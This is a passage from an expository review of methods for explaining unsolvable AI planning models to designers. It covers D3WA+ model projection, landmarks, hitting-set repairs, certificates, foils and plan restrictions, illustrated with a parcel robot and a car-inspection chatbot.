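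In one of their examples, a planetary rover must collect a rock sample and a soil sample. The mission controller asks why it doesn't collect the rock at one waypoint and the soil at another. The system replies that some paths are not traversable, that moving requires a traversable path, and that the rover therefore can't reach the waypoint with the rock.

On the parcel task, this older method would give a weaker answer than D3WA+ can. One level above the smallest failing model, where only at-B is kept, every plan must reach at-B and then delivered. The first unreachable landmark is at-B, and the method can't identify door-open because the model that supplied the landmarks leaves it out. *D3WA+* therefore tests the unsolvable model directly.

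The explanations also differ in purpose. The rover's explanation is complete once the controller accepts that the path is blocked. The parcel designer wrote the requirement for an open door and already accepts it, but learning that nothing opens the door gives the designer a reason to go back to the file.

### Which explanations people chose

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited about 120 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out which explanations people prefer. Participants read a dialogue about moving a package. In one version, Bob proposes a convoluted route with several trucks and a train, and Alice asks him to send the package by plane. Bob must then explain why that is impossible. Each of his possible answers includes the fact that the trucks have little fuel, which Alice didn't know.

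In the first comparison, 45 participants chose among three continuations. Bob could say only that the package can't reach the airport (the unreachable landmark), say this and describe one plan that fails, or leave out the landmark and describe three plans that fail. A control question excluded six people. Of the other 39, 37 chose an answer that included the landmark, and 20 of those chose the landmark alone.

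This result doesn't show much about landmarks, because the answer without one was also the longest. A second comparison separated the two better. Here, 75 people chose between the landmark alone, the landmark with one failed plan, and the failed plan alone. Of the 60 valid responses, 75.4 per cent favoured an answer with the landmark, and 44.2 per cent wanted both the landmark and the plan. (Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 60, though both fit 61.)

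The second comparison gives some support for showing a designer a failed plan and a landmark together, as D3WA+ does. But participants only chose the answer they liked best. They didn't have to find or correct a fault, and Bob's model was right. *D3WA+* also cites the paper for the claim that smaller models make the cause of a failure easier to understand. Sreedharan and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so that claim is plausible but untested.

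*Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019) describes a method that simplifies a map by merging neighbouring cells instead of deleting facts, keeping detail only where the failure depends on it. In a user study, participants marked the area that showed why a puzzle had no solution. The method could focus on parts of the grid much as the participants did, but they disagreed about what counted as an explanation.

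Sreedharan and colleagues also measured how much the models shrank. They used five problems from each of eight planning domains, with three to eight predicates available for deletion, and found an explanation for all 40 within the 100-minute limit. The average time ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for a rover with too little energy.

Forbidding one landmark made each problem in the first five domains unsolvable. The explanations for these problems contained on average between 14 and 48 per cent of the information in the full model. The other three domains came from a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable problems, and their explanations contained 32, 92 and 96 per cent. Projection seems to help most when one blocked step causes the failure, as in the parcel task, and much less when the conflict involves most of the model.

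### Several faults at once

A designer may have made more than one mistake that removes plans. Suppose the parcel designer also left have-parcel out of the effects of load. There are now two minimal failing sets, {have-parcel} and {door-open, at-B}. D3WA+ shows the designer only the smaller one, {have-parcel}. After correcting load, the designer finds that the model is still unsolvable and has to start again.

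The method of Welt and colleagues can list every minimal failing set. It relies on the fact that a projection has a plan exactly when it contains none of these sets, which connects the first two steps of the diagnosis. Deleting at least one fact from each set is therefore necessary and sufficient to restore a plan. The deleted facts are called a hitting set, and deleting the smallest possible hitting set leaves one of the largest solvable models.

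The search proceeds as a tree:

1. Find one minimal failing set, for instance {have-parcel}.
2. For each fact in it, make a branch in which that fact is absent from the model. Here there is one branch, without have-parcel.
3. If the branch is still unsolvable, find a minimal failing set there. This gives {door-open, at-B} and two further branches.
4. If a branch has a plan, stop. The facts deleted along it form a hitting set. The two branches end with {have-parcel, door-open} and {have-parcel, at-B}.

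A tool could show each failing set as soon as it appears, and the designer could tell it to skip facts that are certainly correct. Welt and colleagues call the hitting sets "repairs" but intend them only as a guide to the source of the problem. Deleting door-open from the whole file, for instance, would remove the lock.

One fault can produce several minimal failing sets. In an example from the same paper, which also allows goals to be deleted, one precondition that nothing can satisfy blocks two goals. The result is two minimal failing sets, and the only fact they share is the one behind the precondition. The paper suggests ranking facts by how many sets they appear in, which would put this fact first.

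A complete list doesn't reveal every fault either, because one fault can hide another. Suppose the parcel model is as intended, except that unlock lacks the effect door-open and pick-key lacks the effect have-key. The only minimal failing set is {door-open, at-B}, because the robot can't open the door with or without the key. When the designer restores door-open, the model is still unsolvable, and the new failing set is {have-key, door-open, at-B}. The set is larger even though the designer has fixed one of the two faults.

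Sreedharan and colleagues simulated this process with three chatbot models that had several conditions missing. They made two of the models solvable by correcting one fault after another. On the third, the system ran out of time after two corrections.

*Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to find the largest solvable model. The method looks for the smallest number of variables whose deletion restores a plan, while leaving the goal unchanged. Before searching, it tests the model with only the goal variables kept. If that model has no plan, no such deletion exists. Deciding whether a given number of deletions is enough is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a plan exists.

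The new method builds a collection of sets of variables, each containing at least one variable that must be deleted. It then tries deleting the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set that includes at least one variable from every set collected so far. If there is still no plan, the method uses the failed attempt to add another set to the collection. The older method tries every combination of deletions, smallest first. Welt and colleagues compared the two on problems adapted from the 2016 competition, with 2,000 seconds for each. Of the 388 problems in their table of results, the new method solved 329 and the older one solved 50. The older method found no solutions requiring more than about 12 deletions, but it was sometimes faster when very few were necessary.

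The simpler search may be good enough for a model with one or two typing errors. This conclusion is tentative because Welt and colleagues note that their test problems do not necessarily resemble the mistakes people make, and that they know of no collection of real mistakes.

### Proofs and excuses

All of these methods depend on the planner being right when it reports that no plan exists. If it is wrong, the designer may look for a fault in a model that has none. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a planner bug of this kind in Madagascar, which translates planning problems into logic.

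A planner can prove that a plan exists by presenting it. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) developed a certificate that proves no plan exists. The certificate describes a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. A separate program can check these three properties without repeating the search. They found that producing certificates added a tolerable amount of work and that checking them was feasible in practice.

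For the parcel task, one such set consists of all states in which door-open, at-B and delivered are false. It includes the starting state but no goal state. Pick-key, unlock and load don't add any of the three facts, and move and drop are never applicable in these states, so the robot can't leave the set.

This certificate is easy to read and uses the same three facts as the smallest failing model, but the parcel task is tiny. Certificates are generally hard for people to read, so Sreedharan and colleagues reject them for designers. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) likewise calls them "not very satisfying as explanations". They can't always be short either. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* points out that if every unsolvable task had a short certificate, the problem classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most researchers believe is false.

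Since projection never removes a plan, a certificate for the small model also proves the full model unsolvable. The designer can read the small model while a program checks its certificate. Certificates now exist for other kinds of planning. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), for example, covers tasks whose actions take time and can overlap.

Another approach is to tell the designer what would have to change for the task to have a plan. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) compute such changes in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*. An example is a door that is open from the start, which is the right fact to look at but the wrong correction to make. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to discuss plans with a user, and answers the question "How can I make the task solvable?" by listing goals to give up.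 This is reasonable for a user with too many goals, but the parcel designer has only one, and giving it up would leave the fault in the file.

### When the small model shows the symptom but not the cause

The smallest failing model shows where the requirements cannot be met, which is not always where the designer made the mistake. In the parcel task, the fault is in the unlock action, but that action has no conditions in the small model. A display that hides empty actions would leave it out. The designer sees that move needs an open door and has to remember that unlock was supposed to open it. Remembering this is easy with five actions but could be difficult with fifty.

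Projection can't avoid this problem when the fault is a missing condition, because it only deletes conditions. The conditions that remain may all be correct, as they are here. A designer who assumes that one of the five on the screen must be wrong might remove door-open from the preconditions of move. Both the small model and the full one would then have a plan, but the robot would drive through a locked door.

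Landmarks have the same weakness. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies the idea to systems with continuously changing quantities such as battery charge. In its example, a rover must collect soil and rock on a grid with mountains and craters. The method first ignores the battery to find the cells that every route must pass through, then tests how far the rover can get with its actual charge. The explanation is the first of these cells that the rover can't reach, cell 13. The rover fails because its battery runs out on the way, and a designer who had typed the wrong starting charge would have to work that out from the name of a cell.

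Running the almost-working plan can help, because it shows what happened before the failure. For the rover, it would show the charge falling from cell to cell. For the parcel robot, it shows only load and then a closed door, because the plan (load, move, drop) doesn't include unlock. The designer can insert unlock before move and run the plan again. It still fails at move, but now it fails right after an action that should have opened the door, which makes the missing effect much easier to spot.

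## When the plans are not the ones the designer expected

Once the designer adds door-open to the effects of unlock, the planner finds a plan for the parcel model: unlock, load, move, drop. The designer expected the robot to pick up the key first. Researchers call such an expected alternative a foil. A foil can be a whole plan or part of one, and here it is the single action pick-key.

If the designer expected the robot to use a key when delivering a parcel, but the plan leaves that action out, the designer can ask why the planner omitted it or why the robot can deliver the parcel without it. Both questions concern the same fault, but the first leads to an answer about cost and the second to the precondition missing from the model.

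### Building the foil into the model

Running a foil in the model to see where it fails doesn't work if the foil is partial, because pick-key on its own delivers no parcel in any version of the model. Sreedharan and colleagues expect most foils to be partial, because writing out a full plan takes effort and the conversation logs that chatbot designers use for testing omit internal steps such as web calls.

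D3WA+ therefore compiles the foil into the model, which means that it changes the model so that every plan must contain the foil. The technique comes from plan recognition, where a program infers a person's goal from some of their actions. *RADAR-X* uses the same technique and gives the details. For each action in the foil, the program adds a copy with one extra effect, a marker fact, and makes that marker a goal. Each copy after the first also requires the previous marker, which fixes the order. If the foil is pick-key followed by unlock, the new actions are

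```
(:action pick-key-1
  :precondition (at-A)
  :effect (and (have-key) (met-1)))

(:action unlock-2
  :precondition (and (at-A) (met-1))
  :effect (and (door-open) (met-2)))
```

and the goal becomes {delivered, met-1, met-2}. The original five actions stay in the model, so the planner can fill in whatever the designer left out.

### A foil that the model rules out

If the compiled model has no plan, D3WA+ diagnoses it like any other unsolvable model. But the diagnosis depends on how well the foil is compiled. For example, the model in which the designer put have-key on load instead of unlock wrongly forbids loading the parcel before picking up the key, so the designer offers load followed by pick-key as a foil. The compiled model still has a plan that contains this sequence, because the robot can pick up the key, load the parcel, pick up the key again, and then unlock, move and drop. The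 designer would learn that the foil works and takes six steps instead of five, which is true but misleading.

A stricter compilation avoids this. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues handle questions about order by forbidding the original versions of both actions, so that the robot can't pick up the key at all until it has loaded the parcel. The model is then unsolvable, and its smallest failing version keeps three non-goal facts, one of which is the marker "loaded":

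| Action | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| pick-key | loaded | have-key |
| load | have-key | have-parcel, loaded |
| drop | have-parcel | delivered |

Pick-key and load each have to wait for the other. The designer asked for pick-key to wait for load but never intended the reverse, so the faulty line is now visible on the screen. Projection works better here than it did for the missing effect of unlock because the fault is an extra condition, which projection can display.

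### A foil that works but costs more

If the compiled model does have a plan, the foil is possible. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the system should then show the designer that the foil is no better than the plan the planner already returned. The inequality they print is hard to reconcile with this wording, but the wording gives a usable test, which is whether the lowest-cost plan containing the foil costs at least as much as the returned plan. If every action in the parcel task costs 1, the lowest-cost plan with pick-key costs 5 and the planner's plan costs 4.

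This answer contains a clue, because it presents as optional something the designer thought was necessary, but it may seem irrelevant to a designer who was not trying to save a step. Whether the designer notices depends partly on luck. The compiled model has six shortest plans, since pick-key, unlock and load can come in any order before move. In three of them the robot picks up the key only after it has opened the door, which makes the fault obvious. The other three are the plans the designer wanted, and a designer who sees one of those may conclude that the model is correct.

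### Which step supplies what

For the question "why is this a solution?", Sreedharan and colleagues recommend showing the designer the plan's causal links. A causal link joins the step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs it, provided that no step in between deletes the fact. The starting state can also supply facts, and the goal can need them. These are the links in the planner's four-step plan:

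| Step | Needs | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| unlock | at-A | starting state |
| load | at-A | starting state |
| move | at-A | starting state |
| | door-open | unlock |
| drop | at-B | move |
| | have-parcel | load |
| goal | delivered | drop |

The plan works because the initial state or an earlier action meets every condition it needs. But the row for unlock is missing a precondition. It lists only at-A, so the robot can open the door just by standing next to it.

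The designer still has to notice that a precondition is missing, and the links of the five-step foil make this easier. They are the same as those above, except that pick-key takes at-A from the starting state and supplies nothing to later steps. In the intended model, a link for have-key would run from pick-key to unlock. A program can flag an action with no outgoing links without knowing the intended model, and if the designer expected that action, some later step probably lacks a precondition. Here the designer adds have-key as a precondition of unlock, and the revealed model then matches the intended one.

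Drawing the links may help people read them. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) draws only the facts that enter or leave each action, and colours those that are wrong or missing. The idea came from an earlier tool, Conductor, which draws every fact as a line through the whole plan and becomes crowded when there are many facts. In the *VizXP* study, participants received a faulty description of a delivery task, wrote a plan for it, and then saw the errors explained with either drawings or text. Among the 169 people whose results counted, those with drawings answered an average of 5.4 of 7 comprehension questions correctly, against 4.8 for those with text. Those with drawings were also more likely to correct their plans (70 per cent against 63), but that difference could be due to chance.

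This is only indirect evidence for model designers. The participants corrected plans rather than models, and the program could colour a missing precondition because it had the correct model, which a tool with only the designer's file lacks. Kumar and colleagues also left effects out of their drawings, although an unused effect is the clearest sign of the fault in the parcel model.

### Questions as restrictions on the model

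A foil is one kind of restriction on a plan, and people ask for other kinds too. Krarup and colleagues showed animations of three plans to 15 people from outside the field of planning. In the plans, a family crosses a river, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and a robot arranges objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, 151 of which asked, explicitly or implicitly, why the plan did one thing and not another. The researchers sorted them into seven types and wrote a compilation for each.

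| Question | Times asked | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | A must not occur |
| Why A at this point, and not B? | 35 | B replaces A, and the planner continues from there |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must occur |
| Why does A come before B? | 10 | A may only come after B |
| Why does A happen outside this period? | 6 | A may only happen within it |
| Why does A not happen earlier, or later? | 6 | A must happen earlier, or later, by a given time |
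| Why does A not happen in this period? | 2 | A must happen within it |

These people were judging plans for tasks they already understood. Designers may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues recall that when engineers used a planner to automate drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model, to check that it was correct. They turned to questions about particular actions only once they trusted the model.

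To answer a question, the program turns it into a condition φ and builds a restricted model, M × φ. Every plan of M × φ is a plan of M that also satisfies φ. Restriction can therefore remove plans but never add any, the opposite of projection. The planner solves the restricted model, and the user sees the new plan beside the old one with the differences marked. The user can then ask another question about either plan, and restrictions can accumulate.

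To forbid an action, for instance, the program adds a fact "not done" to both the starting state and the goal, then makes the action delete it. Since nothing restores the fact, no plan can include the action.

Forcing an action into a plan is easier than giving it a purpose. In the main example of Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots deliver pallets in about 20 minutes. A user asks why one robot doesn't prepare a certain shelf. When the planner is forced to include that action, the plan takes 23 minutes. The robot prepares the shelf, neither robot uses it, and the rest of the plan is much as before. A stronger compilation requires the chain of facts that depend on the action to end in a goal. The plan then takes 29 minutes because the robot makes pointless use of the shelf, unloading a pallet onto it and immediately picking the pallet up again.

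The stronger version could be more useful to a designer than its inventors' example suggests. If, before correcting unlock, the parcel designer had required pick-key to contribute to the goal, the planner would have found no plan, since no action needed have-key. The designer would then have learned that the key can't contribute to the delivery, which is a much better hint than a plan with five steps instead of four.

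A designer can also use restrictions to try out a correction. Because the robot never loses the key, requiring unlock to come after pick-key has the same effect on plans as adding the missing precondition. The risk is that the designer gets the expected plan and stops there. Krarup and colleagues point out that, with enough restrictions, a user can steer the planner to any plan the model allows. A faulty model can therefore produce the plan its designer wanted, but the restrictions are temporary, and the fault will still be in the file for the next task. That is acceptable for someone who needs one good plan, but a designer needs a model that works without the restrictions.

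The method is fast enough to use in conversation. In tests with randomly generated questions on 12 problems, the restricted problems typically took less than four seconds longer to solve than the originals. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions, most often when a question forbade an action. Krarup and colleagues only report these failures, so a designer would need the diagnosis for unsolvable models.

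Some random questions led to better plans than the planner had found alone. One cut a plan's duration from 256 to 171. The reply that a foil "is no better" is therefore reliable only if the planner guarantees an optimal plan, and many planners don't.

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the tool on the warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans side by side. The first group typically chose "somewhat agree" when rating whether the explanations were satisfying, while the second was typically neutral. The reported statistical significance is very strong for 20 people, probably because the test counted every rating separately. Several participants also wanted to know the reasons for an action, which they would have to work out themselves from a comparison of two plans.

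### What a foil reveals about preferences

A foil may also express a wish that the model doesn't contain. *RADAR-X* illustrates this with a fire chief who must put out a small fire. The chief's foil has four actions: send small engines, send big engines, post on social media, and address the press. In the system's model, sending small engines rules out sending big ones, and posting on social media rules out addressing the press separately.

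To keep as much of the foil as possible, the system adds a "discard" action for each part. This action only sets the marker, and it costs far more than the real action. In the example, the planner keeps the small engines and the press statement, although the chief may care more about the other two.

To find out, the system can let the chief choose one action from each conflicting pair, or choose among reduced versions of the foil. It finds the pairs by testing subsets of the foil, starting with the smallest. To find the reduced versions, it starts with the whole foil and tests progressively smaller subsets. Each method took about 30 seconds on this foil, but each action added to the foil doubles the number of subsets.

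For a designer, such a conflict may instead expose a mistake in the model. If both kinds of engine should be able to go out together, the designer can use the conflicting pair to find which fact one action deletes and the other needs.

When the foil is possible, reading it as a preference is riskier. The parcel designer's foil could mean "I would like the robot to bring the key" or "the door can't open without the key". A system that assumes the first returns the five-step plan, and unlock remains faulty. The foil shows what the designer expected but not why, so the tool has to ask. Simply asking whether the four-step plan should be possible at all would separate the two readings. If the designer says no, the tool can pass that plan to methods for computing corrections as an example of one that must not work.

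It is unclear how often people would offer a foil. In a study reported in *RADAR-X*, 35 students chose a delivery plan, and the system then showed them a different one. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested the one it did. The students had no stake in the task, and a designer with firm expectations might well ask about foils more often.

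### Unwanted plans nobody asked about

All these questions start from something the designer has noticed. A model usually has many plans, but a planner normally returns only one, and that one may look right. Suppose the parcel model is as intended except that move doesn't delete at-A, so the robot can still load the parcel after leaving A. The model has four shortest plans, which differ only in when the robot loads the parcel. Three are correct, but in the fourth the robot loads the parcel after moving. Whether the designer sees the faulty plan depends on how the planner breaks ties.

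In a given task, a planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan will never return an unwanted plan that costs more than a wanted one. But the unwanted plan may become the lowest-cost plan when the designer changes the starting state or the goal, possibly long after the model has gone into use.

Reading the states as well as the actions helps. In all three correct plans, the state after move contains both at-A and at-B. A designer can see this in a list of the facts after each step, but not in the list of actions.

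The designer can also ask for more plans. Four would be enough here, if the planner lists the shortest first without duplicates, because every longer plan just repeats some action. In D3WA, the designer sees more than one sequence from the start. Its planner prepares for every possible reply from the user, and the designer inspects the resulting graph of conversations before approving the chatbot. The graph includes conversations the designer never thought of, but it shows only the actions the planner chose, not the others the model would allow.

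Restrictions allow a more systematic search because a tool can generate the questions itself. It could forbid each action in turn and list the ones the robot can do without. For the intended parcel model, this list is empty. When unlock lacks its precondition, the list contains pick-key, so the designer learns that the key is unnecessary even without suspecting an error.

The tool could then test, for each pair of actions, whether one can be postponed until after the other. In the intended model, 12 of the 20 possible orders work. If move doesn't delete at-A, a thirteenth also works, in which the robot loads the parcel after moving. A designer reading the list has a good chance of spotting it, since the parcel starts at A.

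The two checks take n² runs of the planner for a model with n actions, which is 25 runs for the parcel task and 2,500 for a model with 50 actions. At four seconds a run, the 50-action model takes nearly three hours. Some runs will end without an answer, and the designer has to read the results and decide which are wrong. The checks also miss faults that involve three or more actions together, or that appear only from a different starting state.

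## A worked case: designing a chatbot with D3WA+

Sreedharan and colleagues created D3WA+ by adding their diagnosis to D3WA, an IBM research tool for designing chatbots that complete a task, such as booking a trip. D3WA stands for Declarative Design of Dialogue Agents for Watson Assistant, IBM's chatbot platform.

Companies that want such a chatbot usually have someone draw its dialogue tree by hand, with a branch for every turn the conversation may take. In *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) instead have the designer describe what the bot can do and a planner work out the conversations.

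### From a list of abilities to a dialogue

The designer first lists variables (the things the bot has to keep track of, such as the user's destination) and then defines actions. A dialogue action sends the user a message, a web action calls another computer system, such as a booking service, and a system action draws a conclusion inside the bot. Each action has needs (its preconditions) and outcomes (the ways the user or the other system may respond). For example, when the bot asks where the user wants to go, the user may name a place, cancel the trip, or write something the bot can't interpret. Each outcome has updates (its effects on the variables).

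The planner needs only a fact such as have-destination in its model, not the name of the place. A separate program called Hovor runs the conversation, stores the user's answer and works out which outcome has occurred. The designer marks the outcomes that complete the task, and D3WA adds the same goal fact to the effects of each one.

From this description the planner builds a graph in which each node is an action of the bot and each edge is an outcome. Muise and colleagues measured how fast the graph grows for a bot that helps someone inspect a car:

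| Parts to inspect | Variables | Actions | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 44 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 31 | 114 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 63 | 272 |

To include one more part, the designer adds only one variable and one action, but the number of nodes roughly doubles, probably because the bot has to distinguish every combination of parts already inspected. For a bot that recommends credit cards, adding a third card took two variables and one action, and the graph grew from 58 nodes to 482. Muise and colleagues count this as a strength because a small edit can update a large part of the bot, but a small mistake can affect just as much of it.

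### Where designers got stuck

A designer who draws a dialogue tree decides what the bot does next at every point. In D3WA, the designer instead describes what each action needs and updates, and the order of the conversation follows from those descriptions. Sreedharan and colleagues report that this suited people with planning experience, but the learning curve was too steep for others, who lost control of the bot because they couldn't foresee what their descriptions would produce. The researchers' evidence is preliminary testing inside IBM, for which they give no numbers. Teixeira and Dragoni, in *Plan and Ontology-Based Dialogue Policies for Healthcare*, write of "significant confusion" among inexperienced authors.

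D3WA already made some concessions to the older way of working. For instance, a designer could force a particular action to follow a particular outcome. Internally, each action then needs its own "enabled" fact, and the outcome deletes all of these facts except the one for the forced action. Muise and colleagues advise using the feature sparingly.

An early aid for models without a plan, the "meta-writer", checked the unfinished file against the minimum requirements of a valid model and suggested additions, such as a new action or outcome. Muise and colleagues admit that a suggestion might be unrelated to what the designer intended, and that it did not show what was wrong. They were already considering the kind of explanation that D3WA+ later provided.

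### Actions with several outcomes

The parcel robot's actions each have one result, but a chatbot's action can have several. An action a has preconditions pre(a) and a set of outcomes o₁, …, oₖ, each with its own add effects addᵢ and delete effects delᵢ. Exactly one outcome occurs, and the bot can't control which.

Planning under this kind of uncertainty needs a special planner, and the diagnosis has to test many projected models, so D3WA+ first converts the model into an ordinary one. This conversion, called determinization, replaces a with k separate actions a₁, …, aₖ, where aᵢ has the preconditions pre(a), the add effects addᵢ and the delete effects delᵢ. The question about the destination becomes three actions: "ask, and the user names a place", "ask, and the user calls off the trip", and "ask, and the reply makes no sense". In effect, the planner picks the user's replies as well as the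 bot's messages.

The diagnosis also deletes facts, and Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the order of the two operations doesn't matter. Let V again be the facts that remain after projection. If the conversion comes first, outcome oᵢ becomes the action aᵢ, and projection then leaves it with

pre(a) ∩ V, addᵢ ∩ V and delᵢ ∩ V.

If projection comes first, it reduces the preconditions of a to pre(a) ∩ V and the effects of oᵢ to addᵢ ∩ V and delᵢ ∩ V. Splitting off that outcome then produces the same action as splitting first. Two outcomes may become identical once projection removes some facts, but a second copy of an action doesn't change what the model allows.

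D3WA+ can therefore convert the model once and do everything else with an ordinary planner. The small model it finds is still a faithful simplification of the chatbot, so the tool can show it to the designer in the original form, with several outcomes per action.

### One lucky run is enough

Sreedharan and colleagues say that a model with uncertain outcomes has a plan if some sequence of actions and outcomes reaches the goal. This is called a weak solution, and it is the most generous of several possible meanings of "has a plan". If even the converted model has no plan, the bot can't complete its task no matter what the user says, so a report of unsolvability always points to a serious fault.

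The designer learns much less when the converted model is solvable. Suppose a shop's bot asks for a card number, which the customer may give or refuse, and the designer has written nothing for the bot to do after a refusal. The converted model contains an action in which the customer gives the number, so it has a plan and counts as solvable, even though the conversation stops whenever the customer refuses. If the planner that builds the dialogue requires a route to the goal after every reply, the designer could even see an empty screen while the diagnosis finds nothing wrong.

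Sreedharan and colleagues justify the conversion by assuming fairness, which means that every outcome of an action has some chance of occurring. Under this assumption, a bot that keeps trying will eventually get the reply it needs. The assumption fits a web service that is busy now and free later. It doesn't fit the refusal, because the bot never gets another try, and it doesn't describe people very well either. Muise and colleagues warn that repeating a question to a user won't eventually produce the desired answer. They leave it to the designer to limit repetition, for instance by adding a fact that the action requires and then deletes.

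### The car-inspection bot

Sreedharan and colleagues' running example is a bot for inspecting four car parts. Either side can lead the conversation. The inspector can report results in any order ("brake pads pass") or ask what's next, in which case the bot takes over and names a part to check. One catch-all action handles whatever the inspector says while leading, and the bot uses other actions to ask for results when it leads.

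A sketch with two parts is enough to follow the designer's mistakes. The starting state is {user-leads} and the goal is {done}.

| Action | Needs | Outcome | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| respond | user-leads | User reports brake pads | Adds brakes-logged |
| | | User reports spark plugs | Adds plugs-logged |
| | | User asks what's next | Adds bot-leads, deletes user-leads |
| ask-brakes | bot-leads | User answers | Adds brakes-logged |
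| | | User takes over | Adds user-leads, deletes bot-leads |
| ask-plugs | bot-leads | User answers | Adds plugs-logged |
| | | User takes over | Adds user-leads, deletes bot-leads |
| finish | brakes-logged, plugs-logged | Inspection ends | Adds done |

The designer forgets two things in the catch-all action, here called respond. The outcome in which the user asks what's next is missing, and the outcome for the spark plugs has no update. The inspector can report the spark plugs, but the bot doesn't record the report. The bot can't ask about them either, because without the missing outcome it never takes the lead in the conversation. In the sketch, either omission alone would leave the model solvable, because the spark plugs could still be logged through either the inspector's report or the bot's question.

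D3WA+ responds with the smallest failing model. For the sketch, the kept set is {bot-leads, plugs-logged}, and the conditions that matter are these:

| Action | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| ask-plugs, user answers | bot-leads | plugs-logged |
| finish | plugs-logged | done |

Only the bot's own question can log the spark plugs. The bot needs the lead to ask it, but nothing in the model gives the bot the lead. Adding plugs-logged to the catch-all action would make a plan possible again, and so would adding the outcome that hands the bot the lead.

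In the tool, the designer works on the small model first. A button switches between it and the full specification, and coloured highlights link each remaining variable to the actions that use it. Sreedharan and colleagues' poster for D3WA+ describes the work as a loop in which the designer repairs the small model, then tests the repair in the full one. The test is necessary because a repair that works in the small model may still fail in the full one.

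The designer adds the missing update for the spark plugs. The small model and the full model now both have a plan, and a dialogue graph appears for the first time. But the graph doesn't look right, because the inspector leads every conversation and the bot never takes over.

The designer now enters a foil, which is the conversation they expected. In it, the inspector reports on the brake pads and asks what's next, and the bot moves on to the spark plugs. D3WA+ lets the designer specify an action without its outcome, which helps when they know what the bot should ask but don't care how the user replies. Any of the separate actions made from that question then satisfies the foil.

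No plan contains this conversation, so the tool repeats the diagnosis on the model that has to include the foil. In the sketch, requiring ask-plugs leaves one fact in the kept set, bot-leads, which the bot's question needs and no action adds. The tool also shows the designer an example plan that fails and the landmark that the bot can't reach. The designer adds the missing outcome to the catch-all action, and the planner returns the full graph of 63 nodes and 272 edges.

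The second failing model is smaller than the first, both in the sketch and in the tool. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that these models do not necessarily shrink or grow steadily as the work proceeds, so a designer cannot judge from their size how much work remains.

The missing spark-plug update would have been harder to find if the designer had restored the handover first. The graph would then contain conversations led by both sides, and the inspection could be completed, so the model would count as solvable. The conversation the designer had in mind would also work. But if the inspector reported the spark plugs without being asked, the bot would record nothing and have to ask about them later. To find the error, someone would have to notice the missing update in the graph or type that report into D3WA's chat panel, where a designer can try out the bot.

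### How small the failing models were

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the car-inspection bot, the credit-card bot and Data Doppelganger, an assistant for data-science tasks such as plotting a graph. They aimed for five faulty versions of each.

For the inspection and data science tasks, they deleted three conditions at random from the add effects and starting facts. Random deletions didn't make the credit-card bot unsolvable, so for each version of it they chose one damaging omission by hand and then deleted two more add effects. They used Fast Downward, a standard planner for ordinary planning problems, with a 60-minute limit.

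| | Car inspection | Data assistant | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions in the results | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions in the full model | 331 | 359 | 2,164 |
| Conditions in the smallest failing model | 40–51 | 23 | 3–61 |
| Share of the full model | 12–15% | 6.4% | 0.1–2.8% |
| Non-goal facts kept | 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Seconds to find the smallest failing model | 111–237 | 9–23 | 29–1,107 |
| Actions in the example plan | 5 | 1 | 4–8 |

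The full sizes can be calculated from the counts and percentages in Sreedharan and colleagues' results. The fifth credit-card version is missing because the search ran out of time, as they note in a footnote.

The reductions are large. In one version of the credit-card bot, the designer would read 3 conditions instead of more than 2,000. The car-inspection models shrink less, although they also keep only two non-goal facts. A fact about who leads the conversation probably occurs in most of the bot's actions, so keeping it also keeps many conditions.

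The 14 results are less varied than they look. All five versions of the data assistant gave a failing model of the same size, and so did three of the five car-inspection versions, which suggests that different random deletions kept blocking the same step. Every fault was an omission, although a designer could just as easily add a precondition that doesn't belong, as with the misplaced have-key in the parcel model. The experiment also set aside the deletions that left the credit-card bot solvable, though these may still have damaged it.

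Sreedharan and colleagues also compared the example plans with plans from a model one step simpler than the smallest failing one. The difference was clear for the car-inspection and credit-card bots, with plans of four to eight actions against one or two. For the data assistant, both plans had a single action, even though the larger model kept 94 per cent of the conditions. A one-action plan can show where the bot fails, but it shows very little of the conversation that should have led there.

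### How long the designer waits

Sreedharan and colleagues describe the tool as "well within the bounds of real-time use", even for the credit-card bot. That is true of parts of the diagnosis. Finding the landmark took about a second, and the quick method of finding a model for the example plan took between one and three seconds. (The exact method took between 6 and 54.)

But the quick method starts from the smallest failing model, which is slow to find. The search took two to four minutes for car inspection and more than 18 minutes for one credit-card version, and for the missing one it was still unfinished after an hour. Ten seconds fits into a working session, and four minutes may be bearable if it saves the designer a long search through the file. Eighteen minutes is too long to count as real time, especially since the designer has to wait again after every repair that leaves the model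 unsolvable.

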